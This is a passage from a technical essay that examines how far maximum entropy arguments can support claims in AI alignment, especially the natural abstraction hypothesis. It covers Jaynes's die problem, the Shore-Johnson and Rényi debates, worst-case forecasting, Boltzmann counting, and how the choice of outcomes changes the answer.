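# How far maximum entropy reasoning can be trusted in arguments about learned abstractions

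## What a maximum entropy argument says, and what abstractions have to do with it

Maximum entropy (maxent) reasoning is a rule for choosing one probability distribution when many fit the available information. Of the distributions that meet the stated constraints, it picks the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how uncertain a distribution leaves us about the outcome. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed it as a general method of inference in 1957. The mathematics came from statistical mechanics, which explains gases and other large systems through probabilities over their particles. Josiah Willard Gibbs had used the same rule there half a century earlier.

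In the early 2020s the rule appeared in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, used it to argue that the concepts minds and neural networks learn should take a particular mathematical form. Other arguments in the field about what kind of system training will produce rely on the closely related assumption that all outcomes are equally likely. Judging such arguments requires a few technical ideas, most of which can be shown with a six-sided die.

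### Entropy and the loaded die

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined the entropy of a distribution that gives probability p(x) to each outcome x as

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that always lands heads has 0, and a fair die has about 2.58. If there are finitely many outcomes and no constraints, the uniform distribution has the highest entropy.

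Constraints change the answer, usually by fixing an expected value. Some function f of the outcome must average to a given number F, so that Σ p(x) f(x) = F. Jaynes's best-known illustration comes from his 1962 lectures at Brandeis University and is reproduced in Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables*. Someone has tossed a die many times and reports only that the average number of spots was 4.5, where a fair die would give about 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss. Here f(x) is the number of spots and F is 4.5.

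Plenty of distributions have that mean. A die that shows only 4 and 5, equally often, has it, with an entropy of 1 bit. So does a die that never shows 1 or 2 and gives each of the other four faces a quarter, with an entropy of 2 bits. To find the highest possible value, attach a Lagrange multiplier to each condition (a number that measures how much the maximum would shift if the condition changed slightly) and look for the point where the combined expression is flat. In natural logarithms the expression is

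−Σ p(x) log p(x) + λ(Σ p(x) f(x) − F) + ν(Σ p(x) − 1)

where the last term makes the probabilities sum to one. Differentiating with respect to each p(x) and setting the result to zero gives −log p(x) − 1 + λf(x) + ν = 0. The logarithm of p(x) is therefore a constant plus λf(x), which means

p(x) = exp(λf(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(λf(x))

It remains to find the λ for which the expected value of f(x) equals F. Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so this distribution is the only maximum. With several constraints, each has its own function and multiplier, and λ·f(x) stands for the sum λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + ⋯.

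On the die, the formula makes each face more probable than the one below it by the same factor, exp(λ). An expected value of 3.5 gives λ = 0, and the answer is uniform. An expected value of 4.5 gives λ ≈ 0.371 and a factor of about 1.45:

| Spots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | .054 | .079 | .114 | .165 | .240 | .347 |

The entropy of this distribution is 2.33 bits, more than either of the two alternatives above and about a quarter of a bit less than that of a fair die. Whether it is reasonable to accept these numbers is disputed, partly because of how the problem divides up the outcomes and partly because of questions about whether the answer is consistent with Bayesian learning.

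### What the entropy is measured from

The die calculation contains an assumption that is easy to overlook. It puts the six faces on an equal footing before the constraint arrives. Relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence, brings the assumption into the open:

D(p‖m) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x))

This quantity is zero when p and m are the same distribution and positive otherwise. The starting point m is called the base measure. Minimizing D under the same constraints gives p(x) = m(x) exp(λ·f(x)) / Z, which is the earlier formula with an extra factor of m(x). Ordinary maxent is the special case where m is uniform. With n outcomes, D then equals log n minus the entropy of p, so minimizing D is the same as maximizing the entropy.

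Maxent requires a base measure m for continuous quantities. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, noted that the obvious continuous version of Shannon's formula changes its value when someone relabels the variable, for instance by describing a square by its area instead of its side. His corrected version has m(x) inside the logarithm, and he showed that if the only constraint is the range of x, the method returns m itself. The base measure is thus already a description of ignorance, and maxent cannot supply it. Textbook cases also depend on the base measure. *Why Are Maximum Entropy Distributions So Ubiquitous?*, which Wentworth posted on the forum LessWrong as johnswentworth (2023), observes that the bell curve for the velocities of gas particles has maximum entropy only relative to a uniform weighting of velocities.

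If the base measure and the functions f stay fixed while λ varies, the formula gives a set of distributions called an exponential family. The bell curves form one such family, with the value and its square as the two functions. The Boltzmann distributions form another. In these, the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−E/(k_BT)), where E is the state's energy, T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The function is E and λ is −1/(k_BT), so heating a gas changes λ but not the function.

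In a comment on Wentworth's post, davidad pointed out that every single distribution is a Boltzmann distribution for some energy function, as long as it agrees with the base measure about which outcomes have probability zero. The energy is minus the logarithm of the probability, suitably scaled. Calling one distribution "maximum entropy" therefore conveys almost nothing until someone names the functions. Another commenter, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, replied that families of distributions are different. Many families, such as mixtures of bell curves, have no short, fixed list of functions that works for every member.

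### Two ideas from statistics

Conditionalization is the standard Bayesian rule for learning. When a person learns that an event e has happened, the new probability of any A becomes P(A | e) = P(A and e) / P(e). Suppose a fair die lands out of sight and a friend reports that the number is even. The probabilities of 1, 3 and 5 drop to zero, and those of 2, 4 and 6 rise from a sixth to a third each. The rule works because "even" picks out a set of faces that already had a probability. "The expected number of spots is 4.5" doesn't pick out a set of faces, so someone whose probabilities cover only the next toss has nothing to condition on. Maxent can still use this information. In Jaynes's view, maxent provides the starting distribution and Bayes' theorem brings in later data.

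A sufficient statistic is a summary of some data that keeps all the information the data contain about another quantity. For example, if a die from the exponential family above, with λ unknown, is tossed 20 times, the probability of the whole sequence is exp(λ × total spots) / Z²⁰. This depends on the tosses only through their total, so the total is all anyone needs from them to estimate λ. The same would be true of 20,000 tosses. Few families of distributions have sufficient statistics that stay the same size however much data comes in. *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (2025) recounts that statisticians first came upon exponential families as exactly the distributions with this property. This result, named after Koopman, Pitman and Darmois, connects maximum entropy to summarizing, and so to abstraction. It holds under some technical conditions, one being that the set of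 possible values must not depend on the unknown quantity.

### Gases, gears and shared concepts

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity, but pressure and temperature are enough to predict whether the air will burst its container or warm a hand. A gear is also an enormous collection of jiggling atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox one needs only the speed at which the gear turns. An abstraction in this sense is a small summary of a complicated system that can be used to answer the questions people ask about that system. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) treats abstraction as compression and adds that a compression is good or bad only relative to a set of queries. For example, rotation speed is a poor summary for a metallurgist who wants to know when the gear will crack.

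Wentworth argues that the world limits which questions are useful, so abstractions need not differ from mind to mind, even though they depend on the questions each mind asks. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of his programme, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. Noise wipes out the effects of each hair's movement within a short distance, so the mouse gains nothing by tracking the cat's individual hairs. The cat's position and direction have lasting effects. An animal or a machine with quite different aims would face the same situation.

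The natural abstraction hypothesis turns this into a general claim. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth divided it into three parts. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds and learning systems will come to use approximately the same summaries. He called the first two empirical and hoped to turn the third into theorems.

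The hypothesis allows for exceptions. Some human words may not match any natural abstraction, and a mind that has never encountered snow will lack the concept. But the hypothesis requires natural concepts to be fairly distinct. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that a system could in principle track a weighted mixture of a gear's speed and its temperature, and that the weights can vary continuously. If the hypothesis is right, learners settle on speed and temperature as separate concepts rather than on any of the mixtures.

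Alignment researchers care about this because the things people value are abstract. People care about their families, trees and windows, and hardly anyone cares about quantum fields. If an AI system represents those things in roughly the way people do, researchers have some hope of finding the concepts inside it and using them to direct it. If it divides the world up differently, an instruction that mentions "people" may not refer to anything in its model of the world. In a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth offered a reason for optimism based on how children learn words. There are 2 to the power 2^1,000,000 ways to sort all possible million-bit images into "apple" and "not apple". A child searching blindly through them would need an impossible number of examples, but real children need only one or two. So children must already have strong expectations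 about what a word could mean, and adults must share them. This is a good argument that humans share some bias, but it is weaker when applied to machines, because they have no ancestors in common with us.

Direct evidence about machines points towards partial convergence. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) compared vision models with one another and with brain scans of people looking at the same images. The models that did better on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, resembled each other more closely, as did those that more closely resembled the human visual cortex. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider convergence largely the default. But Chan, Lang and Jenner called the evidence mixed, citing networks with the same architecture that learned different solutions to the same algebra task.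 *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes most results as showing that some convergence sometimes occurs, and its extent is still unclear.

### The maxent conjecture

None of this yet involves entropy. Two learners could share the concept of temperature whatever the distribution of molecules at a given temperature looks like. In 2022 Wentworth went further and conjectured what that distribution looks like, for natural abstractions in general:

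P[X_L | X_H] = (1/Z) · P[X_L] · exp( λ(X_H) · Σᵢ fᵢ(X_Lᵢ, X_L,pa(i)) )

X_L is the low-level state, such as the positions and velocities of all the molecules, and X_H is the set of high-level variables, such as the temperature. The index i numbers the parts of the low-level state, and pa(i) stands for the "parents" of part i, the other parts that influence it directly. Each fᵢ depends only on part i and its parents, and the exponent adds up these local terms. The multipliers λ depend on the high-level variables and, in Wentworth's proposal, carry the same information. Z again makes the probabilities sum to one.

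This is the die formula applied to a larger system. The base measure is P[X_L], the distribution of the low-level state before anyone learns the high-level variables. The constraints fix the expected value of the summed local terms at a level determined by X_H. In a thin gas, fᵢ is the kinetic energy of molecule i, the sum is the total energy, and λ is −1/k_BT, so it is set by the temperature. The gas fits the formula perfectly, which is expected because the conjecture was modeled on it.

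The conjecture would be a strong claim about cars or trees, and davidad's remark helps show why. If the high-level variable has a thousand possible values, one can always force the exponential form by using a thousand functions, one for each value, each equal to the logarithm of P[X_L | X_H] / P[X_L] at that value (provided no value rules out low-level states that others allow). The conjecture adds that a short list of functions is enough and that each function is a sum of local pieces. If that were true, a program could store a concept as a few functions and multipliers instead of a table of probabilities over an astronomical number of states.

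Wentworth had two partial arguments for the conjecture, one from information that survives over long distances and one from information that many parts of a system share. He later decided that a proof he had been counting on was wrong, and according to Chan, Lang and Jenner he put the chance that the whole conjecture is false at 80 per cent. The natural abstraction hypothesis could still be true if the conjecture is false. Wentworth and Lorell prove a result about when one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's, and their conditions concern independence and redundancy, with no assumption of an exponential form.

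### Four claims that share a name

People use "maxent" for at least four kinds of claim, and the die is a convenient way to pull them apart.

Jaynes originally asked what someone should believe when they have limited information. For someone who knows only that a die's tosses average 4.5 and wants to bet on the next one, maxent gives a six a probability of .347. Such a probability can be reasonable and still tell us very little. In an example from Jaynes, a stray atom sits at one of many sites in a crystal, and X-ray measurements have shown a mild preference for certain sites. Maxent gives a 0.48 chance that the atom will deflect a passing neutron, compared with 0.50 for someone with no information. The formalism also gives a margin of error of 0.35, which is so large that nobody can say much about this atom.

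A prediction of frequencies is riskier. Here it would be that about 34.7 per cent of all those past tosses were sixes, which anyone with access to the record can check. If the die was loaded so that it never showed 1 or 2, the average could still be 4.5 but the prediction would be badly off, and a person who knew only the average could not have foreseen this. Jaynes held that maxent frequencies are overwhelmingly the most likely to appear provided that the analysis includes every constraint at work in the experiment, and he added that the user cannot learn from the mathematics whether it does.

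Wentworth's conjecture is a claim about the form of a learned concept. It describes how low-level states in the world depend on the summaries that learners use, and it is true or false regardless of what anyone believes. The fact that an ignorant observer might reasonably adopt an exponential distribution for a system is not evidence that the system has one.

The last claim concerns a prior over what training produces. The outcomes are trained networks, or the functions they compute. The argument starts by giving them all equal probability, which is maxent without constraints, then rules out those that do not fit the training data and draws its conclusions from the rest. Those conclusions depend heavily on the starting weights, as the image-sorting functions from the apple example show. If all of these functions start with equal weight and those that mislabel any of a thousand training images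 are ruled out, exactly half of the remaining functions will call any new image an apple. On that prior, networks would on average do no better than chance on images they had not seen. Real networks do far better, so training cannot be drawing evenly from the possible functions. Weighting all settings of the network's internal parameters equally is a different prior and gives different answers, because some functions correspond to many more parameter settings than others.

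All four cases have the same parts to inspect: the outcomes, the base measure, the constraints, and the reason for maximizing entropy.

| Claim | Outcomes | Base measure | Constraints | Usual reason for maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on belief | Faces on the next toss | Equal weight on each face | Expected spots equal 4.5 | To assume nothing beyond the information given |
| Prediction of frequencies | Whole sequences of tosses | Equal weight on each sequence | The actual average, plus anything else the die's physics imposes | Far more sequences have these frequencies than any others |
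| Form of a learned concept | Low-level states of a system | P[X_L] | Expected values of sums of local terms | Noise destroys all information except what the system conserves |
| Prior over training results | Parameter settings, or the functions they compute | Equal weight on each setting or each function | Fit to the training data | No known reason to favour one result over another |

A reason that supports a maximum entropy argument in one setting seldom supports it in another. Counting sequences of tosses explains why certain frequencies are likely when every sequence is equally likely. But stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains most neural networks, isn't guaranteed to be equally likely to reach each of the networks it might produce. Anyone applying the counting argument to training has to show separately that these probabilities are roughly equal.

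## Three reasons for choosing the maximum entropy distribution

People give three reasons for choosing the distribution with the highest entropy. One is a counting argument that came from physics. A later argument is based on consistency, and holds that a sound method should not give conflicting answers to the same problem posed in two ways. The third is based on caution, and holds that the maximum entropy distribution is the forecast whose worst possible result is least bad. All three lead to the same formula, so it is easy to take the premises of one and the conclusion of another.

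### Consistency between related problems

John Shore and Rodney Johnson published the best-known consistency argument in 1980. They considered methods that take a base measure and some expected-value constraints and return whichever distribution minimizes a certain function. They left the function open and laid down conditions on the answers. Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, restates the four conditions for ordinary maxent problems:

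- Uniqueness: each problem has exactly one answer.
- Invariance: if someone renames the outcomes, the probabilities move with the names and nothing else changes. For a continuous quantity, the same goes for a change of coordinates.
- Subset independence: information about one group of outcomes leaves the proportions within a separate group alone. If a report concerns only what happens when a die lands on an odd number, then 2, 4 and 6 keep their probabilities relative to one another.
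- System independence: given separate information about a red die and a blue die, it makes no difference whether someone works out each distribution alone or one distribution for both dice together.

Shore and Johnson concluded that any method meeting these conditions gives the same answers as minimizing relative entropy, which is the same as maximizing entropy when the base measure is uniform.

The logarithm in the formula comes from system independence. *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (Jizba and Korbel, 2018) explains that uniqueness, invariance and subset independence already restrict the method to maximizing a sum Σ g(p(x)), with the same function g for every outcome. For the two dice, let p be the probability of one particular pair of faces. Each constraint concerns only one die, so at the maximum the derivative g′(p) equals a term for the red face plus a term for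 the blue face. Shore and Johnson also took p to be a product uv, where u is the probability of the red face and v is the probability of the blue face. Then g′(uv) = A(u) + B(v) for some functions A and B. Among smooth functions, only the logarithm turns products into sums in this way. If g′(p) is −log p plus a constant, maximizing the sum is equivalent to maximizing Shannon's entropy.

Conditions of this kind constrain how a method's answers relate to one another, and a method can meet them all and still be badly wrong about a particular die. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2006) makes this point in his notes, *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, about a related set of axioms by the information theorist Imre Csiszár. He observes that, on a first reading, none of the theorems guarantees accurate or reliable inferences.

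### Does separate information imply independence?

The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink objected to the step at which p becomes a product. Separate information about the red die and the blue die leaves open whether the dice affect each other, as they might if they contained magnets. By writing the joint probability as a product, Shore and Johnson assumed that the dice are independent, which is more than consistency requires. *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (Uffink, 1997) concludes that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or depend on unreasonably strong assumptions.

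One can weaken the condition so that it covers only dice already known to be independent. It then lets in a whole family of alternatives called the Rényi entropies:

R_q(p) = log(Σ p(x)^q) / (1 − q)

Here q is any positive number other than 1, and R_q approaches Shannon's entropy as q approaches 1. The Rényi entropy of two independent systems is the sum of their individual Rényi entropies. So if we know that the dice are independent, and therefore consider only product distributions, maximizing R_q for both dice together gives the same answer as maximizing it for each die separately, whatever the value of q.

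The rules come apart when nobody knows whether two systems are linked. Suppose two coins each have a .7 chance of landing heads, and there is no other information:

| Result | Shannon entropy | Rényi entropy, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | .49 | .45 |
| Only the first coin heads | .21 | .25 |
| Only the second coin heads | .21 | .25 |
| Both tails | .09 | .05 |

Shannon's entropy makes the coins independent. The rule with q = 2 gives them a correlation of about −0.19, so they disagree more often than independent coins would. *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (2019) relates q to correlation in general and finds that the correlation is zero only at q = 1.

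The value of q also determines whether the solution belongs to an exponential family. When q ≠ 1, Jizba and Korbel's solution makes p(x) proportional to (1 + c·f(x)) raised to the power 1/(q − 1), where c is a constant. The exponential form is the main claim of Wentworth's conjecture, so an argument for that form from the axioms must also justify the product step.

Physicists have argued about the step for more than a decade. The dispute was prompted by the Tsallis entropy, (Σ p(x)^q − 1)/(1 − q), which Constantino Tsallis had proposed for systems whose parts interact over long distances. It rises and falls with the Rényi entropy for the same q, so both pick the same distribution. Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2013), in *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data*, objected that such entropies introduce biases that the data don't support. In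 the coin example, the bias is the negative correlation. According to Korbel, Tsallis replied by questioning whether Pressé and his colleagues' reading of the axioms suits strongly correlated systems, and they defended it.

Jizba and Korbel then sided with Uffink. They argued that having no information about an interaction is different from having information that there is no correlation. They proposed treating the product step as a separate axiom, strong system independence, and agreed that Shannon's entropy is the only candidate once this axiom is added. They also gave an example in which the usual rule, which is supposed to add nothing to the data, seems to add a connection. Two qubits, the simplest quantum systems, are entangled if their state is not a mixture of independent states. Suppose the only information is the average result, b, of a certain joint measurement on a scale from −1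 to 1. When b is between about 0.41 and 0.5, maxent gives an entangled state even though an unentangled one fits the same average. Rules with q of 2 or more avoid this. The example does not count against system independence, however, because the measurement involves both qubits at once and the axiom covers only separate information about separate systems.

*Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data* (2018) argues that the Rényi entropies violate both subset independence and system independence. A small calculation supports the claim about system independence. Korbel's version of the weaker axiom requires only that each system's own distribution be the same in the joint problem as in the separate one. For q = 1.5, a spinner that lands on −1, 0 or 1 with an expected value of 0.4 has a .312 chance of landing on 0 when treated alone. When it is treated jointly with a coin that has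 a .8 chance of heads, the chance is .309, although the information about the coin has nothing to do with the spinner. The difference is small, but the axiom requires the two to be equal. The whole family satisfies only the weaker condition for systems already known to be independent.

Recent work mostly accepts Uffink's criticism and examines when to give up Shannon's entropy. *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026) treats Shore and Johnson's uniqueness claim as a mistake. Korbel's review also agrees with Uffink, though Korbel has taken part in the dispute. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025) proposes a further axiom, that nobody should be able to infer q from a uniform distribution, and shows that this axiom selects the Rényi form from among the entropies with the same maximum. The data then have to determine q.

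Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, offer a practical test based on how the number of states grows with the size of a system. If the distribution of a combined system is always the product of its parts' distributions, its effective number of states is the product of the numbers for its parts, and so grows exponentially with size. In some systems, the number of states grows differently. Korbel's review describes a random walk that takes steps less and less often as it ages, so the number of possible paths increases only as a power of the elapsed time. Ferro, Pos and Somazzi consider Shannon's entropy inadequate for such systems. However, a restriction on the possible paths is information, which one could put into the outcomes or the constraints instead of changing the entropy. Korbel notes that Shannon's entropy with a suitable constraint produces the same distributions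 as the Tsallis entropy.

Independence still looks like the better default for someone forming beliefs about the two coins. The information is compatible with a positive correlation as well as a negative one, and the rule with q = 2 picks a negative one of a definite size without justification. But preferring independence is a judgement about sensible defaults, and consistency alone does not require it. Assuming independence is also a poor guide to how the parts of a real system behave, since they usually affect each other.

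### The best forecast in the worst case

In the argument from caution, a distribution is a forecast. A forecaster learns the constraints and announces a distribution p. An opponent then picks the true distribution from all those that meet the constraints. That distribution generates an outcome x, and the forecaster's log loss is −log(p(x)/m(x)), where m is the base measure. The loss is large when the forecaster gave little probability to what happened. Doyle (1982), in *Why maximize entropy?*, described the contest as a game against God and proved that the maxent distribution is the forecaster's best strategy.

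The proof is short when the constraints fix expected values. The maxent distribution is p*(x) = m(x) exp(λ·f(x)) / Z, so its loss on outcome x is

−log(p*(x)/m(x)) = log Z − λ·f(x)

This loss depends on x only through f(x), and f(x) has the same expected value F under every distribution that meets the constraints. The expected loss is therefore log Z − λ·F whatever the opponent does. If the forecaster announces some other distribution p, the opponent can make p* the true distribution. Expected log loss is lowest only when the forecast matches the true distribution, so the expected loss of p is then greater than log Z − λ·F. Every other forecast therefore has a higher worst-case expected loss than p*.

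For the die that averages 4.5, with each face given a weight of 1, the maxent forecast has an expected loss of 2.33 bits a toss under every distribution with that average. A uniform forecast always loses 2.58 bits. A forecast that gives a probability of 1/4 each to 3, 4, 5 and 6 loses 2 bits a toss as long as only those faces come up, but its loss is infinite the first time the die shows a 1 or a 2.

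Grünwald (2013), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, explains the result through gambling. A bookmaker pays six times the stake on whichever face of a die comes up. A gambler spreads all their money over the six faces, then does the same with the winnings on the next toss. If they divide the money according to the maxent probabilities and the die's true mean is 4.5, it grows in the long run by a factor of about 1.195 a toss. No other division guarantees such fast growth. Flemming Topsøe proved an early version of the theorem in 1979, and Grünwald and Philip Dawid extended it to many other losses and constraints in 2004.

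The maxent forecast does equally well under every allowed distribution, so neither the theorem nor the forecast's success is evidence about which one is true. Among dice that average 4.5, the chance of a six can be anything from 0 to .7. A forecaster who uses the maxent distribution, which puts the chance of a six at .347, will correctly predict their average log loss even if the die never shows a six. Grünwald calls such a distribution "wrong yet useful". He proves that the constraints determine a quantity's expected value only if, on the outcomes they allow, the quantity is a weighted sum of the constrained functions plus a constant. The maxent forecast's log loss has this form, but the indicator function for a six does not.

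Also, no opponent chooses the distribution of a real die. Someone with reason to think that some allowed distributions are more likely than others can usually expect to do better than maxent, but will do worse if they are wrong.

The answer also changes with the loss. Forecasters often use squared error, which adds up the squared differences between each face's forecast probability and its outcome, counted as 1 if the face came up and 0 if it didn't. Under that loss, the forecast with the best worst case gives a six a probability of .310 instead of the maxent value of .347. Its probabilities rise from face to face by equal steps, rather than by equal factors as the maxent probabilities do. Maximizing the Rényi entropy with q = 2, a rule that Shore and Johnson meant to exclude, gives the same distribution, so that rule is the cautious choice under squared error.

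Doyle credits Roger Rosenkrantz with a reason for preferring the logarithm, which is that it is roughly the only payment under which a forecaster who knows the true distribution always does best by reporting it. This is right for payments that depend only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Squared error also rewards honesty, but it depends on all six probabilities. The logarithm suits a gambler who reinvests everything, or an engineer compressing a message, for whom −log₂ p(x) is the length in bits of the code for x. Someone placing a single bet has no particular reason to prefer it.

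Finally, the guarantee requires that every mixture of two allowed distributions is also allowed. Constraints on expected values always meet this condition, but other kinds of information may not. In Grünwald's example, a coin's chance of heads is either 0.1 or 0.95, and 0.1 gives the higher entropy. A forecaster who announces 0.1 loses about 3.2 bits per toss on average if the truth is 0.95, whereas one who announces 0.5 loses 1 bit per toss in either case.

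### Counting sequences

The physical argument goes back to Ludwig Boltzmann, who explained why gases settle into certain states by counting the arrangements of particles that produce each one. Korbel illustrates it with five dice whose average is 3.8. A roll of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1 has that average, and so does a roll of four 4s and a 3. The first can come up in 120 orders and the second in only 5, so if all sequences are equally probable, the first is 24 times as likely.

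If n tosses include n₁ ones, n₂ twos and so on, they can come up in n!/(n₁! n₂! ⋯ n₆!) different orders. Stirling's approximation shows that this number is roughly exp(nH(p)) when n is large, where H(p) is the entropy of the list of frequencies p. A modest difference in entropy per toss therefore becomes a huge difference in the number of sequences. For 1,000 tosses averaging 4.5, the maxent frequencies arise from about 10⁹⁶ times as many sequences as 250 each of 3, 4, 5 and 6.

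Jaynes's concentration theorem describes how tightly the sequences cluster. For each sequence of n tosses that meets the constraints, ΔH is the amount by which the entropy of its frequencies falls short of the maximum, measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). For large n, the values of 2nΔH follow a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of outcomes, minus the number of constraints, minus one. The die has 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, and 95 per cent of that distribution lies below 9.49. So 95 per cent of the qualifying sequences of 1,000 tosses have an entropy within 9.49/2,000, or about 0.005 nats, of the maximum, which is 1.614. About 95 per cent of them also contain between 327 and 368 sixes.

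Jan van Campenhout and Thomas Cover proved a companion result about a single toss, the conditional limit theorem, and Csiszár proved a more general form. Suppose the tosses are independent, each with distribution m, and we condition on the average of f over n tosses being equal to F. As n grows, the distribution of any one toss approaches the distribution with expected value F that has the smallest relative entropy from m. We can condition on the average of many tosses because its being equal to F is an event with a probability, which is not true of an expected value for one toss.

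Shalizi shows why relative entropy appears here. By Sanov's theorem, the probability that n independent draws from m have frequencies close to q shrinks roughly as exp(−n D(q‖m)). Conditioning on the average rules out all frequencies with the wrong mean. As n increases, the remaining frequencies with the smallest D take up nearly all the probability. Since every order of the same draws is equally likely, the probabilities for any single draw match those frequencies.

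Boltzmann's derivation for a small part of a large system works in much the same way. Let a small system exchange energy with a vast environment, and suppose that every arrangement of the whole with total energy t is equally probable. When the small system is in state x, with energy E(x), the environment must have energy t − E(x). The probability of x is then proportional to the number of ways the environment can have that energy. Write S for the logarithm of this number:

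P(x) ∝ exp(S(t − E(x))) ≈ exp(S(t) − S′(t)E(x)) ∝ exp(−S′(t)E(x))

The approximation replaces the curve S with a straight line, which works because E(x) is tiny compared with t. The result is a Boltzmann distribution, in which S′(t) is 1/(k_BT), a property of the environment. Dice behave similarly. If 1,000 dice total 4,500 and one of them shows a six, the other 999 must total 4,494. If it shows a five, they must total 4,495. There are about 1.45 times as many ways to reach the lower total, which matches the ratio between the probabilities of neighbouring faces in the maxent distribution.

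This derivation requires a quantity that adds up across the parts, a system much smaller than its surroundings, a smooth S, and equal probabilities for all arrangements of the whole, which physicists often justify by appealing to chaotic motion. It doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. Gibbs's maximum entropy version fixes the expected energy of the whole system instead of its actual energy. Shalizi explains that this makes the calculations much easier and, for a large system in equilibrium, gives almost the same entropy per particle.

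### The prior behind the count

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that the concentration theorem assumes what it is supposed to justify. Counting all sequences equally already means adopting a uniform prior over them, and on that prior the tosses are independent and each face has a chance of exactly one sixth. A person with this prior is certain that the die is fair. They would give less than one chance in 10⁷⁸ to an average of 4.5 or more over 1,000 tosses. If they saw such an average, they would attribute it to chance and still give a six a probability of one sixth on toss 1,001. On this prior, the figure of .347 is right for a toss picked from the 1,000 already made, but the die problem is about the next toss.

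The concentration is much weaker for a person who is unsure whether the die is fair. Suppose they think it may be loaded and spread their prior evenly over all possible sets of six chances. Every combination of face counts then has the same probability, however many sequences produce it. On learning that a long run of tosses averaged 4.5, they would expect about 34 per cent sixes, close to the maxent figure. But the standard deviation of that share would be almost 15 percentage points, compared with 1 point for 1,000 tosses of a die they were sure was fair. Further tosses with the same average would shrink the 1-point deviation towards zero but leave the 15-point deviation unchanged.

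Someone who knows how the die behaves can put this knowledge into m. If the die never shows 1 or 2 and favours none of the other faces, m already has a mean of 4.5, so the conditional limit theorem gives a six a probability of one quarter. The theorem is equally valid for both dice, so choosing between them requires evidence about the die.

This is close to Shalizi's position. He accepts the theorems but rejects maxent as a general method of inference, calling it "a short-cut for exact probability calculations under special circumstances". On his account, the exact calculation starts with a probability model of how the data arise and conditions on the averages. This is laborious, and in those circumstances maxent approximates it well. He adds that physicists are in an unusual position because they can measure only a few totals for a gas, while a data analyst normally has every individual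 measurement. If the analyst uses the complete record of frequencies as the constraint, maxent returns those frequencies. An analyst who keeps only a few averages is assuming that the rest of the record does not matter.

### Which reason supports which claim

The consistency argument works best as advice on what to believe, for a person who knows only a few averages and is willing to treat systems as independent until there is evidence of a link. The worst-case argument supports narrower advice, about which forecast to announce, which code to use or how to divide a stake. This advice applies if log loss measures what the person stands to lose, and they can follow it without believing the probabilities are correct.

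Predicting frequencies requires the counting argument and evidence that the process is like the one in the theorem, with either independent draws from a known m or a small system in equilibrium with a large one. A thin gas meets these conditions well. In the die example, an average of 4.5 is strong evidence that the die isn't fair, but a uniform count assumes that it is.

Wentworth's conjecture is about systems in the world, so Boltzmann's argument is the only one of these that can support it, and only where the argument's conditions hold. Extending the argument from gases to cars or trees would require identifying the quantity that adds up across the parts and showing why, once that quantity is fixed, the probability of each arrangement depends only on the base measure.

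The worst-case argument doesn't seem more relevant if a concept is a learner's internal model and not a feature of the world. Most classifiers do train on cross-entropy, which is another name for average log loss, but this lowers the loss on the training examples and doesn't protect the network against every distribution that shares a few averages with them. A network trained on enough tosses of a die without 1s or 2s would learn to give those faces almost no probability, and would move away from the maxent answer as it improved.

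Of the three reasons, only counting can support a prior over training results. A researcher could choose a uniform distribution over the possible results as a cautious forecast, since it minimizes the worst-case log loss, but that would be no reason to expect training to produce a typical result.

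## Choosing the set of outcomes and the base measure

All three reasons for maximizing entropy start from a list of outcomes. Seidenfeld showed in 1986 that even for a die, describing the same rolls in more detail can change the probabilities of the faces, even if the extra detail is irrelevant to the question.

### One die, two descriptions

Suppose we learn that the expected number of spots when a die is rolled is 55/14, or about 3.93. If the outcomes are the six faces, maxent makes each face about 1.16 times as probable as the face with one fewer spot. Seidenfeld divided the same rolls more finely, into fourteen cells, by the top face and by what the visible side faces show. A roll of 1 has only one cell, and a roll of 3 can fall into any of three.

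| Spots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, six outcomes | .111 | .129 | .150 | .174 | .202 | .234 |
| Number of cells | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Probability, fourteen outcomes | 1/14 | 2/14 | 3/14 | 2/14 | 3/14 | 3/14 |

We get the last row by giving every cell a probability of 1/14. The expected number of spots is then (1 + 4 + 9 + 8 + 15 + 18)/14 = 55/14, which is the reported figure. So a person who uses fourteen cells learns nothing from the report, but a person who uses six has to move away from the uniform distribution.

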